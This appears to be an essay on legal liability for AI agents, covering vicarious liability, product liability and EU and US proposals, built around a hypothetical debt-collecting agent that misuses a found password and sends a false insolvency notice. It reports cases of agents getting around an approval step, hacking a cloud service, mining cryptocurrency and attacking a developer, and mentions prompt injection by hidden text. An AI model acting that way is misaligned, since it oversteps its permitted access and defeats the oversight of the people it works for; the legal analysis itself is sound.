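An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong even if it never ordered it, and often even if it forbade it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company had given its drivers printed cards telling them not to race or obstruct other omnibuses. One driver pulled across the road to block a rival's omnibus and overturned it. Most of the judges held that the company was liable if he had done this in the course of his job and for the company's benefit. Mr Justice Willes said that the law "is not so futile" as to let an employer avoid liability by giving its staff secret instructions.

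An employer's orders do matter when they define the job. In *Beard v London General Omnibus Company* (1900), a conductor drove the omnibus at the end of the route and injured someone. The company was not liable, because his job was to collect fares and nobody had shown that it included driving.

The invoice firm's instruction to be polite and lawful resembles the printed cards. The agent's job was to collect debts, and it did that job in a way the firm had forbidden. The firm would be in the position of the company in *Beard* only if it had given the agent a much narrower job, such as sending only three prepared reminders. Operators rarely do this, because they want the agent to work out the steps.

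*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a similar case from a real company, which a working group of Singapore lawyers had heard about. An agent had fixed a bug, but releasing the fix required approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step. If a human programmer had done that and the release had harmed a customer, the company could hardly have relied on its approval rule as a defence, because releasing fixes was part of the programmer's job.

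### Was the agent still doing its job?

American courts use more than one test to decide whether an act falls within the scope of employment. Under section 7.07 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), employees act within the scope when they perform assigned work or do something subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they follow an independent course of conduct not intended to serve any purpose of the employer. A court would have to infer a software agent's purpose from its logs. Every step the invoice agent took seems aimed at getting the firm paid, so its conduct falls within the scope.

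Judge Henry Friendly used a broader test in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunk Coast Guard seaman, returning to his ship in a floating dry dock, turned some wheels on the dock wall that let water into the tanks. The ship slid off its blocks and part of the dock sank. Friendly held the government liable even though the seaman was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, because sailors coming back drunk is a risk of keeping a crew aboard a ship. He added that the government would not have been liable if the seaman had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, since any customer might do that.

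The invoice firm would also be liable under Friendly's test, because misusing a password is the sort of thing that can happen when someone gives software access to a mailbox and tells it to get money. The two tests give different results only when an agent stops working on its task. IMDA mentions a report of an agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. If the invoice agent had done this on the debtor's servers, the firm would probably not have been liable under section 7.07, because mining had nothing to do with its invoices. Under *Bushey*, the debtor could argue that such diversions are now a known hazard of running agents, but it would need more than one report to show that.

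English judges have called an employee's private detour a "frolic of his own" since *Joel v. Morison* (1834), and the employer is not liable for harm done on one. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v. Various Claimants* (2020), an internal auditor put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a vendetta against it, even though his job had given him access to the data.

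An operator would struggle to show that its agent had gone on a frolic, because the agent usually has no business except the operator's. MJ Rathbun might be an exception. If the agent attacked Shambaugh to get its code accepted, as he believed, it was doing its job badly. If it attacked him only because he had turned it down, the post looks more like the auditor's vendetta. It seems odd that the operator would be better off if the agent had acted more spitefully. Friendly's test mostly avoids this problem, because it depends on the risks that come with the activity, not the worker's motive.

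Yao compares operators to people who hire independent contractors and so are generally not liable for the contractors' torts. This comparison depends on who controls the work. Section 7.07 defines an employee as someone whose principal controls, or has the right to control, "the manner and means" of the work. An employer has this right even if it never uses it. The invoice firm could have dictated the wording of every email, closed off folders or stopped the agent at any moment, so on this test the agent is closer to an employee than to a contractor.

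A firm may still have hired another company as a contractor. If the firm had passed its unpaid invoices to a collection agency that used its own AI agent to chase them, the agency would have been the operator and the firm would have been its customer. A firm that rents an agent and writes the instructions itself is the operator.

### The missing tort

In all these cases a human committed a tort, or at least did something that would count as one, and the dispute was whether the employer had to pay for it. An AI agent cannot commit a tort because it is not a legal person. It owes nobody a duty of care, so it cannot breach one, and there is no liability for the operator to take over. The commentary to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction unexpectedly. A lawyer using section 7.07 against an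 operator therefore has to explain why this commentary, in the same Restatement, should not apply.

Huberman (2021) explains in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* that a tort requires both a wrongful act and a loss caused by that act. If a machine does damage because of something it learned, and no human was careless in programming, instructing or using it, there is a loss but no wrongdoer. The victim then has no tort claim, just as if lightning had struck their house.

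Huberman proposes treating such machines as "pure legal agents without legal personhood". In law, a human employee is both a person, who has rights and can be sued, and an agent, whose acts count as done for somebody else. A machine would be only an agent, so nobody would have to give it property or rights. Courts would look at its behaviour as if it had aims and beliefs, decide whether that behaviour was tortious, and hold whoever deployed it liable if the harm happened in the course of the deployment.

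Huberman rejects the comparison of machines with wild animals and explosives, since many machines may turn out to be safer than the people they replace. Vicarious liability doesn't require the activity to be dangerous, so a firm is liable even for its filing clerk's torts. Huberman wrote about machines with bodies, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, and was mainly concerned with injury and property damage, but the argument about learned behaviour also applies to an agent that only sends emails. Whether deployers should also pay for purely financial losses would depend on the tort that the court attributed to the machine.

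In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior compares several analogies for AI, including products, animals and slaves, and concludes that the principal-agent relationship fits best. She uses it to argue for strict liability for accidents involving AI. The analogy explains well why the person who sends the agent out should pay. It is less convincing as an argument for strict liability, because employers pay only for their employees' torts, not for every accident their employees cause. If Lior's rule covers all harm, it is harsher than the rule for employers. If it covers only torts, a court still needs a way to decide when software has committed one.

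In its 2019 report *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, an expert group that advised the European Commission argued that people who use an autonomous machine should not be less accountable than if they had used a human helper. The group suggested that when a machine does a job a human helper could have done, the operator should be liable as an employer would be for the helper. It thought giving machines legal personality was unnecessary.

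In the invoice case, a court would imagine that a human clerk, instead of the agent, had sent the same false notice without any reason to believe it. The clerk would have committed defamation while trying to collect the firm's invoices, so an American employer would owe the $60,000. The debtor wouldn't have to prove that the firm meant any harm, or that checking the logs once a week was careless. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to ascribe intentions to programs could lead to the same result.

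The outcome depends on what each country's law requires of employers. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer avoids this liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with proper care. A German victim would gain less from the expert group's principle than a French victim would, because French employers have no such defence.

A court that replaces the agent with a human must also decide which human to use. An agent may follow a prompt injection that a clerk would never see, such as white text on a white background. A court that compares the agent with a careful clerk would probably find the agent at fault. At other tasks, agents make fewer mistakes than people, so a human standard would excuse too many of their mistakes. The expert group proposed using the human standard until machines do better than people, and then comparing the machine with other available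 technology. An operator that used an outdated agent could then be liable for a mistake that a reasonable clerk might have made.

### Which master should pay?

Even if an agent counts as an employee, it may be unclear whose employee it is. The developer trained the model and can change its behaviour overnight, a hosting company may run it on its own servers, and the operator gives it a task and access. IMDA's paper says that model developers shape an agent's basic abilities but know little about how people will use it, while those further down the chain know how it will be used but have less control over its underlying behaviour.

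Courts have dealt with this problem when one business lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour board hired out a crane and its driver, who carelessly injured a man. The hirer told the driver which cargo to move, but not how to work the controls. The House of Lords held the board liable because it had kept control over how the driver did his work, even though its contract with the hirer called him the hirer's servant.

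On this reasoning, the developer looks like the harbour board, because the developer decided how the model works and the invoice firm only told it what to do. The comparison is imperfect because the firm could also give orders about method, which an agent usually follows. For example, the firm told the agent to be polite, and the agent complied for three days.

In *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005), the Court of Appeal held two companies vicariously liable for damage caused by the same worker. One company had supplied the man, a fitter's mate, to the other. He crawled through some ducting and broke a sprinkler pipe, which flooded a factory. The court made the companies share the damages equally. Lord Justice May held both liable because both had been entitled to control the man's work, while Lord Justice Rix asked whether he was so much a part of both businesses that both should answer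 for him.

Where strict liability applied, the European expert group preferred to place it on either the front-end operator (here the invoice firm) or the back-end operator (often the developer), depending on which had more control over the risk. The European Parliament later wanted victims to be able to claim from either.

These tests point to different masters for the invoice agent.

| Test | Who is the master? |
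|---|---|
| Control over how the agent works (*Mersey Docks*) | Mostly the developer, though the firm could also give orders about method |
| Control over the risk (EU expert group) | Probably the firm, because it decided which emails the agent could open, unless the model was unusually prone to misuse passwords |
| Benefit from the task | The firm, which gets its invoices paid, while the developer earns a fee |
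| Part of the business (*Viasystems*) | The firm, and perhaps the developer too |

A host that only supplies computing power does badly on all four tests for being the agent's employer. Its ability to switch the agent off is weak evidence that it is the employer, because an electricity company can do that too.

Control over the risk seems the most sensible test for dividing the loss, because it takes account of what each party could have changed. But it is a poor test for the victim. The debtor knows whose invoices the agent was collecting, but would have to learn a great deal about the model to say who controlled what. A rule like the one in *Viasystems* would let the debtor sue the firm for all $60,000 and leave the firm to recover a share from the developer. The Singapore group discussed a similar arrangement, in which one party would compensate the victim first and then seek contributions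 from the others. Some members worried about how long the second stage would take, since it would involve complex technical evidence.

According to Pinsent Masons, a panel of English legal experts thinks that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. Employment law doesn't reduce an employer's liability because a worker has more independence. A hospital gives a surgeon far more discretion than a porter, and it is just as liable for the surgeon's mistakes. However, a developer can still update its model after deployment, which gives it more control over the agent than a medical school has over a surgeon it trained.

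### The chatbot as part of the website

Courts have so far avoided the missing tort by not treating AI as an employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case that supporters of California's AB 316 cited, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy did not allow this. The tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information*).

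According to a passage quoted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. This was a strange argument, because companies are regularly liable for what their staff tell customers. It would have failed even if Moffatt had been talking to a human. The tribunal instead rejected it because the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", so Air Canada was liable for its own negligence.

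The decision is weak authority. It came from a small claims tribunal, and Hedley (2024), in the same email discussion among private-law scholars, thought its analysis was superficial. It also concerned a customer who had relied on what the company told him, whereas the invoice debtor was a stranger.

Two German rulings from May 2026 contain much more reasoning. On 12 May the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in a case about a beauty clinic whose chatbot had wrongly told a visitor that its two celebrity doctors were specialists in plastic surgery. The clinic said that the chatbot worked autonomously and had been given no incorrect information. In the judgment, which the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, the court called the chatbot a technical means of communication, not a third party, and therefore treated its answers as the clinic's own conduct.

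After the complaint, the clinic added an instruction about specialist titles and a filter that blocked the word, and the false answers stopped. This was the court's main evidence that the clinic controlled the chatbot. An outside firm had built the chatbot for the clinic, but the court held the clinic responsible for that firm too, under section 8(2) of the German Unfair Competition Act. This part of the ruling does resemble vicarious liability, though for the human contractor and not the software.

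On 28 May a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. When people searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, the overview answered yes and linked the publisher to unrelated, dubious companies. None of the web pages behind the summary made that connection.

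German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to other people's false statements, so it has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. But the Munich court held Google directly responsible for its AI overview because the overview was Google's own statement. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court also noted that the publisher could not have sued the owners of the web pages, since they had never made the claims in the overview. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links, but the court found that a false statement can still do harm even if readers could check it.

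*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) cites related rulings in Frankfurt and Hamburg and concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". That may be too broad, because the Hamm court left open whether a company is responsible for answers that a user provoked with leading questions, and it allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that Google said it intended to appeal too.

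The Hamm ruling would be more useful to the invoice debtor than the Munich one, because the clinic in the Hamm case, like the invoice firm, used a tool that another company had made. The clinic and the firm had each chosen their tool and could limit what it did. In the Munich case, Google built and ran the system itself. Both German courts ordered the defendants to stop making the false statements, and German law does not require fault for such an order. But to get $60,000 in damages, the debtor would generally have to prove that the firm was at fault.

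DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say. But neither the Canadian tribunal nor the Hamm court made a careful company pay damages for an unforeseeable answer. The tribunal found negligence, and the Hamm court imposed an order and €260 in warning costs.

### What the British and Singaporean lawyers concluded

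*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, addresses vicarious liability directly. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it for the taskforce, a group of judges, barristers and academics. The statement does not bind any court, but courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* by Whittaker, who advised on the 2026 statement.

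According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI, because a party can only be vicariously liable for another legal person who is also liable. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses AI carelessly. If the invoice firm's bookkeeper had carelessly given the agent access to the old emails, the debtor could sue the firm for the bookkeeper's negligence, but would have to prove that the bookkeeper was careless.

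English law can also hold a careful party liable through non-delegable duties. Whoever owes such a duty remains responsible for the result even after handing the work to somebody else. A hospital owes one to its patients, and an employer owes its staff a safe system of work. The taskforce thinks a hospital would probably be liable if an AI harmed a patient whom the hospital had to protect, even if the hospital had not been negligent in allowing the use of AI. The invoice firm owed the debtor no such duty, because the debtor had not placed itself in the firm's care.

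For defamation, the taskforce suggests that a person is a publisher if they participated in or authorised the publication. They are more likely to count as one if they review the text first or deliberately use AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. MJ Rathbun's operator reviewed nothing, but had told the agent to blog often, which comes fairly close to authorising whatever it posted. The invoice firm had authorised emails to a debtor but not to the debtor's clients, so it has a better argument that it published nothing. Under the rule in *Limpus* that argument would fail, since a clerk who writes to the wrong people is still collecting debts.

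The Singapore group also started from the position that AI agents are not legal persons. It briefly considered whether the law of agency could make deployers responsible for acts they had authorised, then turned to contract and tort. Solicitors Journal, which compared the British and Singaporean documents, found no court case anywhere that dealt directly with an autonomous agent.

The third part of the Singapore paper works through an invented case much like that of the invoice agent. Alice tells her AI assistant to book a popular class that opens at midnight, and always instructs it to ask her before doing anything sensitive. The cloud service that stores her details is down, so the assistant hacks into it. The hack disrupts the service further and exposes other customers' files, and thieves use some of the data. The assistant's notes show that it would normally have consulted Alice, but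 she was asleep and the class was filling up.

If Alice had employed a human assistant who did this, she would probably have to pay, because the assistant was doing her errand and her instruction to ask first would protect her no more than the cards protected the omnibus company. The group was reluctant to expect so much of someone who isn't a technical expert. Its members discussed judging Alice by what a reasonable non-technical user would do, and doubted she should have to watch the assistant constantly. But they also noticed that the break-in could have happened even if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care. The company that built the assistant had tried to settle the matter in advance by stating in its terms of use that users remained responsible for whatever the assistant did.

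## When should the maker pay?

Terms of use like those may bind Alice, who accepted them, but the customers whose files were exposed never agreed to them and can still sue the company that built the assistant. Lawyers would think first of product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. The victim needs no contract with the maker and, in theory, doesn't have to show that the maker was careless.

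### Three kinds of defect

Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded and cut her hand. She won her negligence case in California's highest court in 1944. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wrote separately that a manufacturer should be liable for a defective product even without proof of carelessness. Shrestha's *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?* calls Traynor's opinion an influential argument for strict product liability. Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) now divides defects into three kinds.

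| Defect | What the victim must show | Example for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | One customer's copy lacks a safety check that all the others have |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it | Every copy will use any password it finds |
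| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them | The maker's tests revealed the problem with passwords, and the manual omits it |

Only the manufacturing rule is fully strict. In a design case, the court compares the cost of the alternative with the harm it would prevent, much as the Hand formula does. Suppose the invoice agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $60,000 loss, which it would avoid by asking for confirmation before using a password it had found. The expected loss is $1,200 a year. If answering the requests takes $1,000 of a customer's staff time a year, the agent is probably defective without them, but if it takes $1,500, the agent is probably not defective and the maker owes the victim nothing.

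A design claim still has some advantages over negligence. The jury judges the product, so the victim doesn't have to find out which engineer made the mistake. Some states also make the claim easier to prove. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

US courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

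### Is a disobedient agent defective?

Product law is about safety, and obedience is a poor measure of how safe an agent is. Most people would call the invoice firm's agent faulty, because the firm asked for polite and lawful conduct and the agent broke into a portal. But disobedience can also make an agent safer, as when it refuses an order to forge a signature, and an agent that will forge anything on request is dangerous even though it obeys.

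The debtor would prefer to call the fault a manufacturing defect, because it would then not have to propose a better design. It could argue that the maker intended the agent to follow lawful instructions, but the agent did not. The maker would reply that the firm's copy is identical to everyone else's. That reply will probably succeed, though it is weaker if the maker has published a document describing how its model should behave, because such a document resembles a specification.

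In a design case, the debtor has to identify an alternative design. If it argues that the model should have been trained better, it needs an expert who can explain how and show that this would have worked. The debtor has an easier case if it criticises the software around the model, which could have blocked any password the firm had not supplied for the job, or held messages to new recipients until somebody approved them. Coding agents such as Claude Code already ask for approval before some actions, so the maker could hardly argue that approval steps were impossible.

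The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US states, would have courts ask whether people were genuinely able to understand, direct and countermand the model, so that someone could have prevented the harm. Controls that are impractical in real conditions would not be enough to protect the developer from liability. For example, a log that only an engineer can read is of little use to five people chasing invoices.

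Shrestha argues that harms from autonomous AI result from human influence, not human design. Under her approach, a court would first decide whether the harm came from the AI's independent judgment, then weigh whether the maker or the user had more influence on that judgment. But the maker chose to sell something that exercises independent judgment, which looks like a design decision.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that a vendor might also face a claim for failing to warn deployers that its agent could enter other companies' systems. The invoice debtor would have to prove that the firm would have read such a warning and locked away its old emails. A warning would not excuse the maker from making a cheap fix, since the Restatement's commentary says that warnings are no substitute for a reasonably safe design. Frankfurt Kurnit thinks negligence claims may come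 to dominate anyway, because they are more flexible.

### Europe's new directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

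Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. The victim doesn't have to propose an alternative design. The preamble adds that a manufacturer whose product has "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

However, manufacturers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The invoice agent's maker would say that nobody could have discovered that it would announce an insolvency. A victim would answer that the defect was that the agent would use any password it found, and that ordinary testing could have revealed this. As with foreseeability in negligence, the result depends on how broadly the court describes the defect.

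The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, as in Escola. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Victims do not have to explain how an AI system works, and the manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

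The rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, and the European Union corrected it in May. An agent already on sale by then stays under the 1985 directive until somebody substantially modifies it, and a software update can count as a substantial modification.

EU countries must write the directive into national law, but by September 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith. Another twelve countries had drafts. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. The national versions will also differ. Finland won't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the test for difficulty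 in proving a claim.

### Why the invoice debtor may get nothing

Under the directive, only human beings can claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. The invoice debtor has no claim because it is a company, and it would have none anyway because it lost only money. A business would therefore recover nothing for $60,000 in lost orders. If the agent had instead entered a private customer's account and wiped the family photos, that customer could claim the cost of recovering them, which might be €300.

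Victims of the two real incidents would do little better. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and Scott Shambaugh would need to prove a psychological injury because harm to reputation is not on the list. The debtor would probably also fail under American product liability law, which generally covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself. The economic loss rule bars most claims for purely financial loss. The debtor could still bring its defamation claim against the firm.

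Some operators may have to cover financial losses themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such losses.

Carolina Rossini concludes in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2 December 2026) that essential gaps remain in liability for agents, "especially for AI model developers". The invoice case supports that conclusion. Even a debtor who could prove that the model was badly designed might have no product claim against the company that designed it.

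European politicians disagree about whether to legislate again. In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

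Neither argument addresses the invoice debtor's case. The AI Act sets safety duties but does not give victims a right to damages, and the new directive already covers exploding chargers. A new act would help the debtor only if it covered businesses and financial losses. Van Sparrentak's proposal addresses another gap, because she wants the act to cover testing and development, including tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

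### When the operator becomes the manufacturer

An operator can take on a manufacturer's liability by changing the product. Under the directive, this happens if the operator makes a "substantial modification" outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the product or puts it into service. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

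The invoice firm wrote instructions and connected a mailbox, as the maker expected its customers to do, so it is still only an operator. A firm that retrained the same agent to trade shares would probably become a manufacturer. Switching off an approval step is harder to classify. If the product offers a switch for this, the maker presumably foresaw that customers would use it. A firm that rewrites the software to remove a block the maker meant to be permanent has a much weaker claim to be only an operator.

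An operator can also become a manufacturer without changing the software. ActuIA points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand counts as one. A bookkeeping company that rents an agent and sells it to clients under its own name could therefore be liable for defects it had no way to find.

The Future of Life Institute's bill is more lenient towards operators than the directive. It would never treat routine fine-tuning (further training on new examples), prompt engineering or connecting the model to documents as a substantial alteration. It would also exclude any change that the developer knew, or should have known, releasing the model would enable. Suppose a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, and an operator trains away its refusal to hack. Under the bill, the developer could remain the manufacturer, because people routinely do this to downloadable models.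 Under the directive, the manufacturer would more likely be the operator if it used the altered model commercially.

### Two American bills

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, who later announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). It would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. For a design defect, the victim would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was available, as under the Restatement.

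Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines a deployer as anyone who "uses or operates" an AI system, which includes the invoice firm. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the system or "intentionally misuses" it contrary to its intended use. The misuse condition is an intent test, but the operator need only intend the misuse, not the harm. The invoice firm used its agent to collect invoices, as intended. Leaving a password within reach was at worst careless, so the bill would not make the firm liable for it. The debtor could probably still sue the firm for negligence under state law, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

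If the victim has sued a solvent developer within the court's reach, the court must dismiss a deployer that has neither modified nor misused the system. If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay everything the developer would have owed, even if the deployer did nothing wrong. It could then seek the money from the developer, but a claim against an insolvent company is worth little. Firms therefore have a good reason to check who made their agent and whether that company is likely to stay in business.

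Two parts of the bill look badly drafted. The headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, so a company like the debtor might have no claim of its own. Where both developer and deployer are at fault, the bill makes each jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". But joint and several liability is for the whole amount, so a court would have to decide whether each owes the whole or only a portion.

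The Future of Life Institute's bill covers only frontier models. It treats the developer as the manufacturer, but if the model was defective, any deployer whose acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm could be jointly liable. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), the institute's summary for legislators, says that liability "only falls on frontier AI developers", but then says that deployers can be jointly and severally liable. The bill's text supports the second statement. The institute's other bill, on catastrophic harm, does exempt unaffiliated operators.

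| | EU directive | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally pays | The manufacturer | The developer | The frontier developer |
| When an operator pays | It substantially modifies the product or sells it under its own name | It modifies or intentionally misuses the system, or the developer cannot pay or be sued | It helped cause the harm, and the model was defective |
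| Contract terms | Cannot reduce what the victim is owed | Cannot unreasonably limit liability | Cannot make others reimburse the developer |
| The invoice debtor | Gets nothing | May not be able to sue | Depends on the state's rule about financial loss |

### Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The party that should pay is therefore the "cheapest cost avoider", the one that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff restated the test as who is best placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of preventing them, and to act on that comparison. A court applying this version would not need to work out the right precaution itself.

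Suppose the invoice harm came from a flaw in the model, an unusual tendency to use any password it finds. The developer could correct this for $100,000, while each customer could guard against it with an hour's work costing $40. If the developer has more than 2,500 customers, its fix is cheaper than having each of them guard against the flaw separately. The developer also sees failures across all its customers, not just those of one firm's agent.

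When **excessive access** causes the harm, the operator should usually pay. Only the firm knew what was in its old emails, and it could have closed off that folder in an hour. But if the product required access to the whole mailbox and offered no way to exclude folders, the developer could have prevented the harm more easily.

**A failure to check** is also the operator's responsibility, because nobody else was going to read the firm's logs, unless the developer could have provided a cheaper safeguard. Daily checks would cost the firm about $2,000 a year. An automatic alert whenever the agent writes to a new recipient might cost the developer a few cents per customer and reach the firm within minutes. If so, the developer should pay if it didn't provide the alert, and the firm should pay if it ignored one.

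The policy group interface suggests the UK's Automated Vehicles Act as a model, saying that it moves liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once the vehicle is autonomous enough. This makes sense under Calabresi's test, because a passenger in a self-driving car can do very little to prevent a crash. An AI agent's operator can do much more to prevent harm, because it decides which accounts the agent can open, even when the agent becomes more autonomous.

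Calabresi's test can also put the loss on the victim. The debtor might have stopped the agent by requiring a code from a phone as well as a password, a precaution it needed against human thieves anyway. Courts can reduce the debtor's damages to account for its carelessness. But applying the test strictly could leave the whole loss with a debtor that had nothing to do with the agent.

### Dividing the $60,000

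Most real cases have several causes. Suppose a court allows the debtor's claim and finds the developer 70% responsible and the firm 30%. Under joint and several liability, the debtor can collect all $60,000 from the developer, which can then demand $18,000 from the firm in a claim lawyers call contribution. If each defendant owed only its own share, the debtor would have to collect from both, and would lose $18,000 if the firm could not pay.

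Courts need evidence to set each party's percentage of liability, and one agent may combine a model, software and tools from three companies. Srinivasan (2026) argues that legislators should require systems for tracing who did what before harm occurs and courts have to improvise. The Future of Life Institute's bill lists factors for dividing liability, including how much each party's actions contributed to the harm and what that party knew about the model's risks. It also requires developers to keep records for at least six years.

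A contract can undo the court's division of liability. If the developer's terms require the firm to reimburse it for any claim arising from the firm's use, the firm ends up paying all $60,000, although the court held it only 30% responsible. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers routinely shift liability this way to businesses that can do little to test or fix the model. Its bill would void such terms, but the developer could still claim contribution for the firm's own share.

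The EU directive is less protective of operators. It prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes the victim, but it does not stop the manufacturer from later recovering the money from a business customer, which is mostly a matter for national law. A bank with its own security team might reasonably accept that risk in return for a lower price, because it can control the agent better than the manufacturer can. A five-person firm is more likely to accept the terms without reading them.

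### Would the firm stop checking?

If the developer always pays, the firm saves money by supervising less. On the higher of the earlier estimates, daily checks cost $2,000 a year and prevent $3,000 in expected losses. A firm that bears the whole loss will make the checks, but a firm that pays nothing, or always pays 30%, will not, because the checks would save it at most $900.

A firm that pays only part of a loss is more likely to take a precaution if it is cheap. If closing off old emails prevents the same loss for $40, a firm that pays 30% of that loss will still do it. A firm that pays nothing has no financial reason to spend even $40. This is the weakness of the AI LEAD Act's rule on dismissing deployers, at least where the victim has no other claim against the firm.

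The developer could give the firm a reason to be careful by requiring approval for risky acts, charging more to customers who switch off the safeguards, or suspending accounts that ignore alerts. Developers that host their agents can often see whether a customer does these things, but they cannot easily tell whether anyone at the firm reads the logs attentively. They may also hesitate to annoy paying customers to protect strangers, unless the likely damages exceed what those customers are worth to them.

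Courts could also make the firm's share depend on its conduct, so that a firm that skipped worthwhile checks would owe much more than one that made them. The factors in the Future of Life Institute's bill do this only indirectly, because they cover what each party knew and how much it contributed to the harm and to the defect, but not how carefully it supervised the agent. A firm that never opened the logs might argue for a smaller share because it knew less.

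## Is liability without fault fair?

Suppose the invoice firm had taken every reasonable precaution, and the agent had still sent the false notice. Strict liability would make the firm pay the $60,000. That might lead other firms to supervise their agents better, but it could be unfair to this one.

### Letting the loss lie where it falls

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, made the classic argument against making such a firm pay. In Lecture III of *The Common Law* (1881), he wrote that "loss from accident must lie where it falls". He argued that people are liable only for their acts because an act involves a choice. Choice matters only because it lets people avoid harm, and nobody can avoid harm that nobody could have foreseen. In his words, "A choice which entails a concealed consequence is as to that consequence no choice." Making someone pay for unforeseeable harm,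 he argued, would be like making them insure their neighbour against lightning.

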